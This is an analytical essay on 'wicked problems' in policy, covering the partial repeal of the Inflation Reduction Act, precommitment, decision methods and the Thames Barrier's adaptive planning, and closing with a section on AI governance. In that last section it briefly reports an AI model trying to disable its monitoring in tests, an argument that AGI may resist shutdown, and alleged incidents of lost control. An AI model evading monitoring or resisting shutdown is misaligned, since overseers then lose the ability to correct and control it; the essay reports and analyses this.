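The Clean Power Plan itself never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the EPA repealed it in 2019, and in 2022 the Court ruled that the agency had no authority for a plan of that kind. Emissions from American power plants still fell by the 32 per cent that the plan required by 2030, and did so by 2019, largely because gas, wind and solar power had become cheap.

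Lazarus also discussed the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and supported the agency's climate rules. He wrote that the administration would be "hard pressed" to build a case against the finding that could survive in court. In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, the EPA repealed the finding and the vehicle standards that depended on it. The strong science behind the finding did not prevent this, because the EPA relied mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, under which it cannot regulate vehicle emissions to address global warming. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

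State powers, which Lazarus had wanted to protect, were vulnerable too. In June 2025 Congress revoked California's permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered tax credits, grants and loans for wind and solar farms, batteries, electric cars and factories, but put no general price on carbon emissions. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* explains that the Act's designers hoped people who benefited would mobilise to defend it. The Act was a single large law, as Lazarus had imagined, designed with the attention to coalitions that Levin and colleagues recommended. But it passed with only Democratic votes, through a budget procedure that could also let a simple majority in each chamber repeal its tax credits.

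At first the coalition seemed to be forming. In August 2024, 18 Republican members of Congress wrote to the Speaker of the House urging caution about repeal, according to Latitude Media's *Two years post IRA, a reckoning of its impacts*. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 Republican representatives who might oppose full repeal, based partly on how much of the Act's money was going to their districts. The Republican majority was so small that a handful of them could have blocked repeal.

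In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that removed much of the climate programme. Only two House Republicans voted against it, one because of the deficit and the other mainly because of cuts to health insurance for poor people.

| Support under the 2022 Act | What Congress did in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credits for buyers of electric cars | Ended them after September 2025 |
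| Credit for households that buy solar panels | Ended it after December 2025 |
| Credits for new wind and solar farms | Kept them only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Kept them in full for projects that start by 2033, with new limits on Chinese involvement |
| Credits for making clean-energy components | Kept most, but ended those for wind components after 2027 |
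| Credit for capturing carbon dioxide | Kept it |
| Credit for biofuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |

Path dependence can explain part of this pattern. Someone who has bought an electric car gains nothing from the next buyer's credit, whereas a battery factory earns a credit on every unit it makes and employs people who want that credit to continue. But nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture also had Republican supporters long before 2022, and Trump had opposed wind power for years. The remaining credits may have survived more because of old alliances than because of new ones the Act created.

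Grants that had already been awarded were also at risk. The New Republic reported that the EPA cancelled one to Climate United, a non-profit clean-energy lender, because the administration's priorities had changed. The dispute went to court.

### Whether the beneficiaries defended it

People who lived near the new projects did become more favourable to renewable energy. The Act paid larger credits in areas with both fossil-fuel jobs and unemployment at or above the national average. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) compares some of these areas with others that had similar fossil-fuel employment but lower unemployment. By 2024 the areas with larger credits had 33 per cent more renewable energy capital, or 11 per cent more after allowing for projects that companies had planned before the Act. Construction wages were 7 per cent higher.

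Support for laws requiring a minimum share of renewable electricity rose by 5 percentage points more in these areas than in the comparison areas. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points from a baseline of 50 per cent, and among parents of either party by about 8 points. This is good evidence that benefits can change opinions within about two years. However, the survey asked about state requirements for renewable power, not the federal credits that Congress later cut, and support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise.

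More favourable opinions did not bring the Democrats more votes. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the Act with similar counties that did not, and finds no consistent electoral reward or punishment in the presidential, congressional and governors' races of 2024. Avoiding a backlash was a modest success, since earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms. But the lack of a reward left Republican members of Congress with little electoral reason to fear repealing the Act.

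E&E News' *Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA* describes research showing that many voters had either not heard of the Inflation Reduction Act or credited their state's governor, who usually attended the opening ceremonies. Companies thanked both parties to stay out of partisan fights. According to Harvard FAS, the same research found that half of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats thought green projects benefited their local economy. The researchers concluded that the Act fell short of creating the political feedback its designers wanted, and that its partial repeal took place outside the realm of public opinion.

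The Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* recommends that designers explain the benefits clearly, help local beneficiaries to organise, and consider how federal programmes affect state and local politics. These suggestions are reasonable, but they are based on one failure, and nobody has yet shown that they would have saved the credits.

The Act also had less than three years to build support, and factories that had not yet opened had no workers to defend them. The health care law that Obama signed in 2010 had seven years before Republicans came within one Senate vote of repealing its main provisions, and by then millions of people knew they could lose their insurance. Levin and colleagues had noticed how quickly one small part of that law, which lets young adults stay on a parent's plan until they are 26, gained a constituency. That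 provision is still in force.

### Locking in the wrong answer

A policy that is hard to reverse is dangerous if it turns out to be a mistake, as Cashore, one of the four scholars behind the remedy, concedes in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's article. He wants policymakers to give a plausible reason to expect path dependence and to explain how the policy would help keep warming below 2 degrees. One of his examples shows how speculative such reasons can be. Moose eat vegetation and so reduce the carbon that Canadian forests store, which means that selling more hunting licences might help the climate. The businesses that grew up around hunting would then make the policy hard to reverse.

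Whether a government should lock in a policy depends partly on how likely the policy is to work. Suppose a policy would run for 20 years, gaining 1 a year if it works and losing 2 a year if it proves harmful. If nobody can reverse it, the total is +20 or −40. If later governments can reverse it, suppose they drop a harmful policy after four years, for a total of −8. Suppose also that there is an even chance that a hostile government drops a working policy after four years, so a working policy gains 12 on average. If *p* is the probability that the policy works, locking it in is worth 60*p* − 40 and leaving it open is worth 20*p* − 8. Locking it in is better only when *p* is above 0.8.

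A government can be sure enough that emissions have to fall to make that objective hard to reverse. It can rarely be as sure which technology or subsidy is best, which is a reason to keep those choices easy to change, as in a pandemic. Levin and colleagues recognise the danger of supporting "technological losers". They cite California's early wind subsidies, which rewarded cheap turbines that performed badly and gave wind power a reputation for being unreliable. Germany, by contrast, paid for research on a variety of turbine designs.

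American biofuel policy shows how hard it can be to correct a doubtful choice. Since 2005 Congress has required refiners to blend ethanol, mostly from maize, into petrol. Scientists disagree about whether maize ethanol reduces emissions once they count the emissions from forest and grassland that farmers convert to cropland as a result. But maize growers and ethanol plants depend on the requirement and defend it effectively. When Congress extended the biofuel credit in 2025, it also told officials to stop counting those indirect emissions from land. These beneficiaries protect the policy as Levin and colleagues would hope, even though it may not reduce emissions.

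### Binding later voters

Keith Cole, who directed legislative and regulatory affairs at General Motors, objected to precommitment on principle. He wrote that Lazarus's proposals would stalk future generations "like zombies from a bad movie", because decisions by long-dead legislators would replace the wisdom of the living.

Lazarus (2010), in *A Reply*, answered that the present generation will constrain later ones whatever it does. If it does not cut emissions, it will leave them an atmosphere they can do little to repair, whereas Congress can always amend a law, even one designed to be hard to change. He added that Americans already accept many such constraints. The Constitution prevents voters from electing the same president more than twice, and the Federal Reserve System protects monetary policy from daily politics.

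The comparison between a law and an atmosphere is persuasive, because carbon dioxide lasts far longer than any statute. The claim that Congress could easily correct a mistake is weaker. Lazarus expected powerful groups to press for change if greenhouse gases turned out to be harmless, but the ethanol case suggests that a policy's defenders can be powerful too. His constitutional examples also had very broad support when they began. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, whereas a party that holds Congress by a few votes could use precommitment to protect a law that half the country opposes. The other party could then do the same, for example by giving oil companies 30-year drilling rights and compensation if a later government cancels them.

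### Muddling through

Jonathan Gilligan and Michael Vandenbergh, of Vanderbilt University, think climate policy would do better without the concept of wicked problems. They regard it as a rhetorical device that was useful against overconfident planners in the early 1970s but is now unhelpful and may even be harmful. They credit Lazarus for stressing urgency. For practical guidance, they turn to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who in 1959 described policymaking as "muddling through". In his account, officials compare a few options that differ only slightly from current policy, choose one that enough people can accept, and correct it as they learn. They don't first have to agree on a definition of the problem or on their ultimate values.

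Muddling through describes much of American climate policy. After the 2009 climate bill failed, states adopted their own targets, agencies issued rules one at a time, and energy prices drove much of the fall in emissions. Muddling through also limits the damage from mistakes, because each step is small.

Rittel and Webber had already criticized this approach in 1973, arguing that small improvements need not add up to a better overall result. Replacing a coal plant with a gas plant, for example, roughly halves the carbon dioxide from each unit of electricity. But the gas plant may run for 40 years, and its owners and workers will then oppose a switch to wind or solar power. Each replacement is an improvement, but together they can leave a country stuck at half its former emissions.

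The pace of the steps matters too. A steady cut of 2 per cent a year takes 34 years to halve emissions, while 6 per cent takes 11. Morgan (2016), in *Climate policy needs more than muddling*, accepted that the world was at last muddling towards a range of policies to reduce emissions, but argued that this would not be enough.

Levin and colleagues use progressive steps to try to answer Rittel and Webber's objection. A step counts as progressive only if the people who benefit from it will want the next one. A subsidy for gas plants fails that test, while a subsidy for solar panels may pass it, because makers and installers of panels gain from further cuts in emissions. Cashore's main example of success is Germany's feed-in tariff, which guaranteed people a price for solar electricity for 20 years. The guarantee protected those who had already installed panels even after the government sharply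 cut the payments for new ones. More than 100 other jurisdictions copied the scheme, and the growing market helped to make panels much cheaper around the world. Manufacturers would still know how to produce cheap panels if a later government ended the subsidy.

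## Methods for deciding when people disagree about the problem

Muddling through works only if officials agree on what counts as a correction. A police chief and a doctor who study the same drug policy may want to change it in opposite directions, and they will not learn who is right by taking another small step. Planners, political scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to decide despite such disagreement.

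### Planning as argument

Rittel proposed organising the argument. He told an audience in Karlsruhe in 1971 that wicked problems involve a "symmetry of ignorance", meaning that everyone affected by a plan knows something relevant, and no degree or rank makes one person's view of what ought to happen better than another's. He thought planners should therefore bring out people's reasons, including the value judgements that experts would otherwise make in private.

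Rittel had already helped to design a tool for this, the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel (1970) described in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. An issue is a question on which people disagree. Each answer to it is a position, and people give arguments for or against each position. Any position or argument can raise a further issue. According to the abstract in CogNexus' *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, Kunz and Rittel meant the system to support political decisions, and they put questions of fact in a separate category.

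Suppose a river has flooded Mill Lane, a street of 40 houses and two cafés, three times in ten years. A map of the dispute might begin like this:

- Issue 1: How should the council protect Mill Lane?
  - Position A: Raise the river wall by half a metre.
    - For: The present wall has failed three times.
    - Against: A higher wall would hide the river, and the cafés depend on the view.
  - Position B: Fit flood doors and pumps in every house.
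    - For: Builders could finish before next winter.
    - Against: The pumps are useless when nobody is at home.
- Question of fact: How often would the river overflow the higher wall?
- Issue 2 (from the argument against A): Should the council compensate the cafés?
- Issue 3 (from a taxpayer in another street): Should the council buy the houses and let the lane flood?

A hydrologist can answer the question of fact but cannot settle any of the three issues. Issue 3 comes from someone who frames the problem differently and thinks the trouble is that people live there at all. In an ordinary consultation about the height of the wall, officials could set that comment aside as off-topic. On the map, they have to answer it or leave it visibly unanswered. But the map does not show how strong each argument is, and it has no entry for a tenant who never came to a meeting.

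The best-known trial took place at the computer company NCR. *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes how a software team there used the method, typing its issues, positions and arguments as indented text. In a follow-up article the next year, Yakemovic and Conklin reported that copying these notes into a graphical program had exposed 11 design errors. They estimated that catching the errors saved three to six times what the note-taking had cost.

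That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from people who were promoting the method and had no comparison team. The programmers also worked for one employer and would all have agreed on what counted as a design error, whereas people arguing about Mill Lane have no such common standard. The study is better evidence that IBIS catches oversights than that it helps opponents agree, and few successes of this kind have been published.

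### Who gets to decide

An argument map does not settle who makes the decision. Roberts (2000) starts with that question in *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*. She calls a problem wicked when people disagree about both the problem and the solution, and describes three ways of coping, which depend on who holds power. The effects on evidence in this table follow mostly from her examples.

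| Strategy | When people can use it | What happens to evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | A few people hold the power | They or their experts choose what to study, and outsiders have little chance to check it | Low, unless they are wrong and have to start again |
| Competitive | Many people hold power and struggle over it | Each side collects what helps its case and attacks the rest | Often years, and a deadlock may have no end |
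| Collaborative | Many people hold power and do not contest it | People pool what they know | Many meetings before any decision |

The United States Congress used an authoritative strategy to close military bases. Each member would defend the base in their own district or state, so Congress left the list of closures to a commission and agreed in advance to accept or reject it as a whole.

Experts with that kind of authority can also be wrong. Roberts's best example is a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, that released arsenic into the air. EPA analysts built a model to estimate how many people the arsenic would kill, but residents later pointed out that the analysts had made false assumptions about the terrain. The analysts had also left out the jobs that would be lost if the plant shut, because the agency's mandate was the environment. Checking the model more carefully would have corrected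 the terrain error, but the jobs were missing because of how the agency had framed the problem. Residents noticed the omission because the smelter affected both their air and their wages.

The Port of Oakland in California shows the risk of settling disagreements through competition. Supporters and opponents fought for years, in court and before regulators, over dredging the harbour for larger container ships. Meanwhile, the Port of Los Angeles set up a forum of agencies and cities to agree on its own expansion, and took business that Oakland could not handle. Roberts also cites the Oakland freeway that stayed closed after the 1989 earthquake because people could not agree on how to repair it, at an estimated cost of $23 million a year in extra transport and fuel. Her figure does not include the dispute's benefit to West Oakland, which the old road had divided. The state eventually built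 the replacement around the neighbourhood.

Roberts credits competition with encouraging new ideas and stopping any one group from keeping power for good. She also reports an argument in favour of deadlock, that perhaps the government should not act if people have reached no clear agreement. That argument is reasonable for a dispute over a golf course, but it fails for a super-wicked problem because time is running out and doing nothing is also a choice.

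Collaboration takes time because organisations have to reach understandings with one another. If every pair has to do so, 5 organisations need 10 understandings and 20 need 190. Roberts notes that officials from strict hierarchies also have to learn how to collaborate. In the worst case, people talk for months and end up more entrenched than when they started.

Her conditions limit collaboration more than its popularity suggests. It is possible only where people are not fighting over power, which excludes many of the disputes Rittel and Webber had in mind. The families of the Tremé in New Orleans, for example, could not have collaborated with highway planners who did not need their consent.

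### Clumsy solutions

Collaboration may still end with one frame beating the others. Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006), in *Clumsy solutions for a complex world*, argue that successful policies tend to combine frames instead. Their theory, which grew out of the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work, holds that people organise social life in four basic ways, each with its own account of what is wrong. Three of these, the hierarchical, the individualist and the egalitarian, lie behind the climate stories about planning, markets and wasteful consumption that the Australian commission described. Fatalists, the fourth group, doubt that anyone can do much. Verweij and colleagues think that each view includes some wisdom the others miss, and that each needs the others to last. They call a policy that draws on all of them a clumsy solution.

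The term "clumsy solutions" goes back to Michael Schapiro's 1988 phrase "clumsy institution". Schapiro wanted to escape the idea that people who face contradictory definitions of a problem must choose one and reject the rest, according to a passage from Verweij's book included in Solving for Pattern's *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013).

A single policy can partly satisfy people who define a problem differently. Oregon's 2024 drug law is a fair example, although nobody designed it from this theory. It restored criminal penalties for possession, which satisfied people who saw a crime problem. It also encouraged counties to offer treatment instead of prosecution, which suited those who saw a health problem. Sealing the records of people who completed a programme partly met the objection about rights.

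Verweij (2008) argued in *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, was hindering the effort to limit warming. He set out to outline policies that would be worth having even if fears about climate change proved unfounded. Research on cheap clean power fits that description, since a person who doubts the danger may still want lower bills and cleaner air. People can then support the same policy for different reasons, without first agreeing about the danger.

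Combining frames is harder when they conflict directly. Someone who thinks emissions must reach zero and someone who thinks warming is harmless can share a research budget, but any limit on emissions will displease one of them. If one group's view rests on a false belief, such as the idea, which an Oxford model allowed for, that half of Britain had caught COVID-19 by March 2020, giving every frame a share can also carry part of that error into the policy.

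Testing the claim that successful policies tend to be clumsy also requires looking at clumsy policies that failed. The Inflation Reduction Act, for example, appealed to people who cared about the climate, factory jobs or competition with China, but Congress removed much of it within three years.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people agree on what they want to avoid but disagree about how likely it is. This is a form of deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values to use. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be completed in these cases because it needs a probability for each possible future.

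Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and uses a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without saying which is most likely. The analyst then looks for what the bad results have in common. For example, a city's flood plan might fail only if the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres and the walls are in poor repair. The planners change the plan to cope with that combination and test it again, repeating this until they are willing to accept the remaining risks. People with different forecasts can work on this together, since they only have to agree that a future is possible.

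In Lima, analysts working with the World Bank tested the water company's long-term investment plan in this way. They concluded that the company could save more than $600 million by dropping some of the projects and still supply the city about as reliably. This result comes from a model, and no one will know for decades whether the dropped projects would have been useful.

One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. Suppose a city is deciding about a sea wall. Its losses, in millions of pounds, include construction costs and flood damage.

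| Choice | Loss if the sea rises a little | Loss if it rises a lot | Regret, small rise | Regret, large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full wall now | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait | 2 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Build in stages | 5 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the rise is small, waiting is best, with a loss of 2. Building the whole wall loses 10, so its regret is 8. If the rise is large, building the whole wall now is best, with a loss of 10. Waiting loses 30, so its regret is 20. Building in stages is not the best choice in either future, but its largest regret is only 4, so a city that wants to limit its worst mistake should choose it.

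Staging also appeals to many people who do trust probabilities. If *p* is the chance of a large rise, the average loss is 10 for building now, 2 + 28*p* for waiting and 5 + 9*p* for staging. Staging has the lowest average loss when *p* is between about 16 and 56 per cent. An engineer who thinks the chance is 20 per cent and a campaigner who thinks it is 50 per cent can therefore vote for the same plan without agreeing on the probability.

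A weakness of the rule is that adding a losing choice can change which choice wins. Suppose somebody adds a fourth choice, moving everyone off the waterfront, with a loss of 25 if the rise is small and 4 if it is large. The best result for a large rise is now 4 instead of 10, so the largest regret is 10 for staging and 8 for building now. Moving everyone has a largest regret of 23, so it loses, but adding it has changed the winner from staging to building now. Rittel and Webber's property 6, that nobody can list all the possible solutions, therefore matters even for a method designed for uncertainty. The city should check whether its answer changes when more choices are added.

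The numbers in the table also apply only if everyone agrees about losses. A fisherman and a hotel owner might assign quite different losses to a wall that blocks the beach, and each would then need a separate table.

### Triggers on the Thames

Building in stages requires deciding when to start the next stage. With the adaptive pathways method, planners set out several possible sequences of measures in advance. They state the condition under which each measure will no longer be good enough, and they watch for signs that the condition is approaching. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners adopted such a plan for the Thames in 2012.

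The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984. It and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments form the main part of a system that protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The barrier is high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, according to the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review of its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2021).

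One of the plan's triggers is the number of times the barrier closes. Its operators shut the gates when a tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream, which will happen more often as the sea rises. They need time between closures for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. With higher walls upstream, the operators can let more tides through and close the gates less often. The walls therefore have to be raised before closures pass the limit.

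Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that estimates when that will be by simulating many possible combinations of sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow. The program's results and newer climate projections led the Environment Agency to bring forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the same update moved the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040.

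The required wall heights stay the same when the dates change. Like a thermostatic institution, the agency keeps its standard of protection and adjusts the timetable. It reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes, and updates the whole plan every ten years.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options for the decision due by 2040. They include improving the present barrier, storing flood water on marshes, and building a new barrier further downstream. Four of them have very similar balances of cost and benefit, so the agency loses little by leaving the choice open. Flood storage would need more reliable forecasts than the agency has now. Barriers with a second set of gates and locks are too expensive to justify on current projections, although the agency expects to need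 one by 2120 whichever option it picks.

The drawback of leaving the choice open is that the agency wants rights to the land for every option until it has chosen, in an estuary where land is in great demand. The approach is almost the opposite of designing policies that resist reversal, and it suits cases where people agree on the objective but not yet on the means.

The triggers also depend on forecasts, because defences take so long to build that planners cannot wait for the water to reach a set level. If a new defence must work by year *T* and takes *L* years to plan and build, the decision is due in year *T* − *L*. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. At the faster rate, half a metre would take about 140 years. The agency's deadlines assume that the rise will keep accelerating,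 and for the ten-year review the agency used the highest rate in the official projections.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's main web page, has carried a summary of the 15-year monitoring review since 6 August 2026. The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it was closing more often than expected. They expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. If it took the full 30 years, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030.

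The published plan still gives 2070 as the date by which the chosen option must be working. With a building time of 30 years, that allows a decision in 2040. If London needs the new barrier by 2060, the decision is due in 2030, and if it needs it by 2050, the government should have decided in 2020. There is a similar doubt about the upstream walls, because the 50-closure limit could be reached 15 years before the deadline for raising them. The monitoring detected that conditions were changing faster than planned, but even a plan with excellent triggers can leave too little time to respond.

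### Whether the methods improve decisions

Researchers have measured collaboration more directly than the other methods, with mixed results. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese examined rules that the EPA had negotiated with affected industries and campaigners, hoping to save time and avoid lawsuits. In 1997 he reported that the negotiated rules took about as long as others, nearly three years, and that opponents had challenged 6 of 12 in court, a higher rate than for the agency's other major rules. Supporters of negotiation disputed which rules and lawsuits he should have counted. The agency had also chosen which rules to negotiate, so the negotiated rules may have differed from the others from the start.

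The evidence on environmental results is better. Tyler Scott (2015) compared American river basins with and without collaborative groups, and found cleaner water and healthier streams in those with groups. Groups that managed projects achieved more than those that only planned or informed the public. In a meta-analysis of 305 cases of environmental decision making, Jens Newig and colleagues found that participation generally went with stronger environmental protection, particularly when participants had real power over the decision. Neither study was an experiment. People are more likely to form groups where they already get on, and such places may look after their rivers anyway.

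A group with real power can still miss a relevant way of framing the problem. IBIS lets any participant raise a new issue, but not people outside the discussion. The Thames plan counts public attitudes to flood risk among its ten indicators, yet for the ten-year review the agency cancelled its survey of the public because of COVID-19 and surveyed only organisations. The agency also accepts that flood risk will grow in parts of the outer estuary, where it judges that better defences for mostly empty marshland would be poor value. That may be sensible, but no trigger will reopen the decision unless the people who live there, or someone speaking for them, can challenge how the agency measures value.

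Unequal power is hard to correct from inside a meeting. Suppose a factory owner and the neighbours negotiate over smoke. If the talks fail, the owner carries on or goes to court, while the neighbours continue to breathe the smoke. The owner can therefore hold out longer and will probably get better terms, even if the discussion is polite. A law that halts the smoke until the parties agree would shift the advantage to the neighbours, but someone with authority would have to pass it.

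The most obvious limit is time, since an epidemic does not allow for weeks of meetings. A government can hold the debate in advance, much as London has over the Thames, but it cannot prepare for every way people will frame a new disease. In early 2020, few governments had planned for a dispute over schools.

Adaptive pathways and robust decision making are too recent to judge by the floods or shortages they have prevented. On the Thames, planners have twice had reason to revisit the dates in their plan, and in 2023 they moved them. They have not yet had to switch to a different pathway, which will be a harder test because the walls and land they have already paid for will give them a reason to keep the old one. The Environment Agency can recommend a new barrier, but ministers would have to find the £20 billion, and they will have left office long before the barrier is first used.

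## The concept applied to artificial intelligence

The planners of the Thames defences agree that they want to prevent flooding, and they can use tide gauges to measure how fast the sea is rising. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have no comparable measure of its dangers, and people disagree about which dangers matter most. Several writers have therefore called AI a wicked problem, although they do not all mean the same problem.

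### Assistants, wind farms and reefs

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) applies the term to introducing AI assistants, programs that act on a user's behalf, in a way that benefits society. An assistant can serve its user well and still harm others. For example, software that buys up concert tickets for resale makes money for its owner at the expense of everyone else who wants to go.

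Gabriel and colleagues conclude that regulators should be sceptical when a developer calls an AI assistant safe before release, because small controlled experiments cannot reproduce its effects on a whole society. Researchers should keep measuring those effects after release, including on people who do not use assistants. Regulators may also need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant, much as aircraft makers must recall faulty products.

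This is sensible advice, but it depends on a definition that reverses Rittel and Webber's. Gabriel and colleagues define wicked problems as those that people must solve step by step, using feedback from the solutions they try. Rittel and Webber thought that planners could not learn this way, because every attempt is a one-shot operation (property 5). The power to withdraw an assistant is useful only if withdrawal prevents or undoes most of the harm, and in that case property 5 mostly doesn't hold.

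In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) grades the problems to which people apply AI by two criteria, whether people understand the causes and whether they agree on what they want. Steering a wind farm's turbines to produce the most electricity meets both. Cameras that help rangers catch poachers work as intended, but they also record local people, so the dispute is about values. Nearly everyone wants coral reefs to recover, but nobody can reliably predict how they will respond to a new climate. AI-guided farming meets neither criterion, since its long-term effects on soil and farm ownership are unclear, and agribusinesses and smallholders want different things.

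Pérez-Ortiz does not rate the wickedness of AI governance, but some of its parts can be distinguished by the same questions. Most people want to stop fabricated sexual images of real people and know how offenders make them. People understand how the police use facial recognition but disagree about whether they should. Nearly everyone wants humans to keep control of advanced AI, but researchers do not know how systems much more capable than today's would behave. AI's effect on jobs is uncertain, and employers and workers may disagree about what a good outcome would be. AI governance is therefore too broad to have a single degree of wickedness.

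### AGI and the ten properties

The most systematic comparison is *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025), by the legal scholar Doker. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could match or surpass people across many kinds of intellectual work. Doker finds that AGI has all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems.

| Property | Doker's argument | Is it specific to AI? |
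|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Experts disagree about what general intelligence is | Partly: legislators must define a technology whose arrival experts dispute |
| 2. No stopping rule | AGI may keep improving and resist shutdown | Yes |
| 3. Better or worse, not true or false | Cultures disagree about which values a system should follow | No |
| 4. No final test | A system that runs health care could help at first and neglect some groups later | No |
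| 5. One-shot operations | The European Union (EU) left AGI out of its AI Act, and an AGI's own decisions may be irreversible | Partly: the first point applies to any law |
| 6. No complete list of solutions | Governments have tried ethical guidelines, sector rules and general laws | No |
| 7. Essentially unique | People have never met an intelligence equal to their own | Yes |
| 8. Symptom of another problem | Commercial motives and human prejudice shape the systems | No |
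| 9. Several explanations | Engineers, ethicists and economists see different problems | No |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Society may get no second chance | No: nuclear power raises the same worry |

Six of the ten matches would therefore fit most policies, or at least most policies on dangerous technology. Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that all new technologies pose wicked problems, which would make AI an ordinary case.

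Doker's most AI-specific match is with property 2, that wicked problems have no stopping rule, but it changes the property's meaning. Rittel and Webber meant that planners get no sign that they have done enough, while Doker means that the technology itself may not stop. Doker cites tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases when told to pursue a goal at all costs. That is a reason to worry about control, but it has little to do with how planners decide when to stop.

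For property 5, Doker's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016 after users fed it similar material. Microsoft soon shut it down, so Tay better illustrates a mistake that was easy to stop. Mistakes in published models are harder to undo because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on a large scientific review of the same name, 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source.

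Doker wants regulators to start before AGI arrives, coordinate internationally and keep revising their rules. They could begin with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision. The advice to keep revising is hard to reconcile with the claim that there will be no second chance. Revision helps only if people survive a mistake and can correct it, so the rules for the most dangerous systems would have to work the first time.

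### The super-wicked features in December 2026

AI policy is under time pressure but has no known deadline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the review that BISI summarised, drew on more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries. It concluded that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

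Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", but a regulator who spent the year studying half-hour tasks would have learned mostly about outdated systems.

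*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that early choices about design and governance can create lasting path dependence. Lazarus's account of time pressure, in which a problem gets harder the longer society waits, therefore suits AI better than a fixed deadline for action.

The pressure also differs from that of climate change, because developers can choose to slow down. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has delayed training its next model by six weeks, to January. The company also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve future ones. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed with their own calls to pace AI. But a company can delay only its own models, so a wider slowdown depends largely on who has the authority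 to bind the other developers.

Authority over AI is fairly strong within some jurisdictions and weak between them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

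California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI systems. The incidents include a July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

No institution can bind both the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

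The leading developers also propose many of the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and that most such measures are still voluntary. This resembles Lazarus's account of climate change, in which those best placed to act caused the problem and have the least immediate incentive to solve it. The wider claim that everyone is responsible fits AI less well, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

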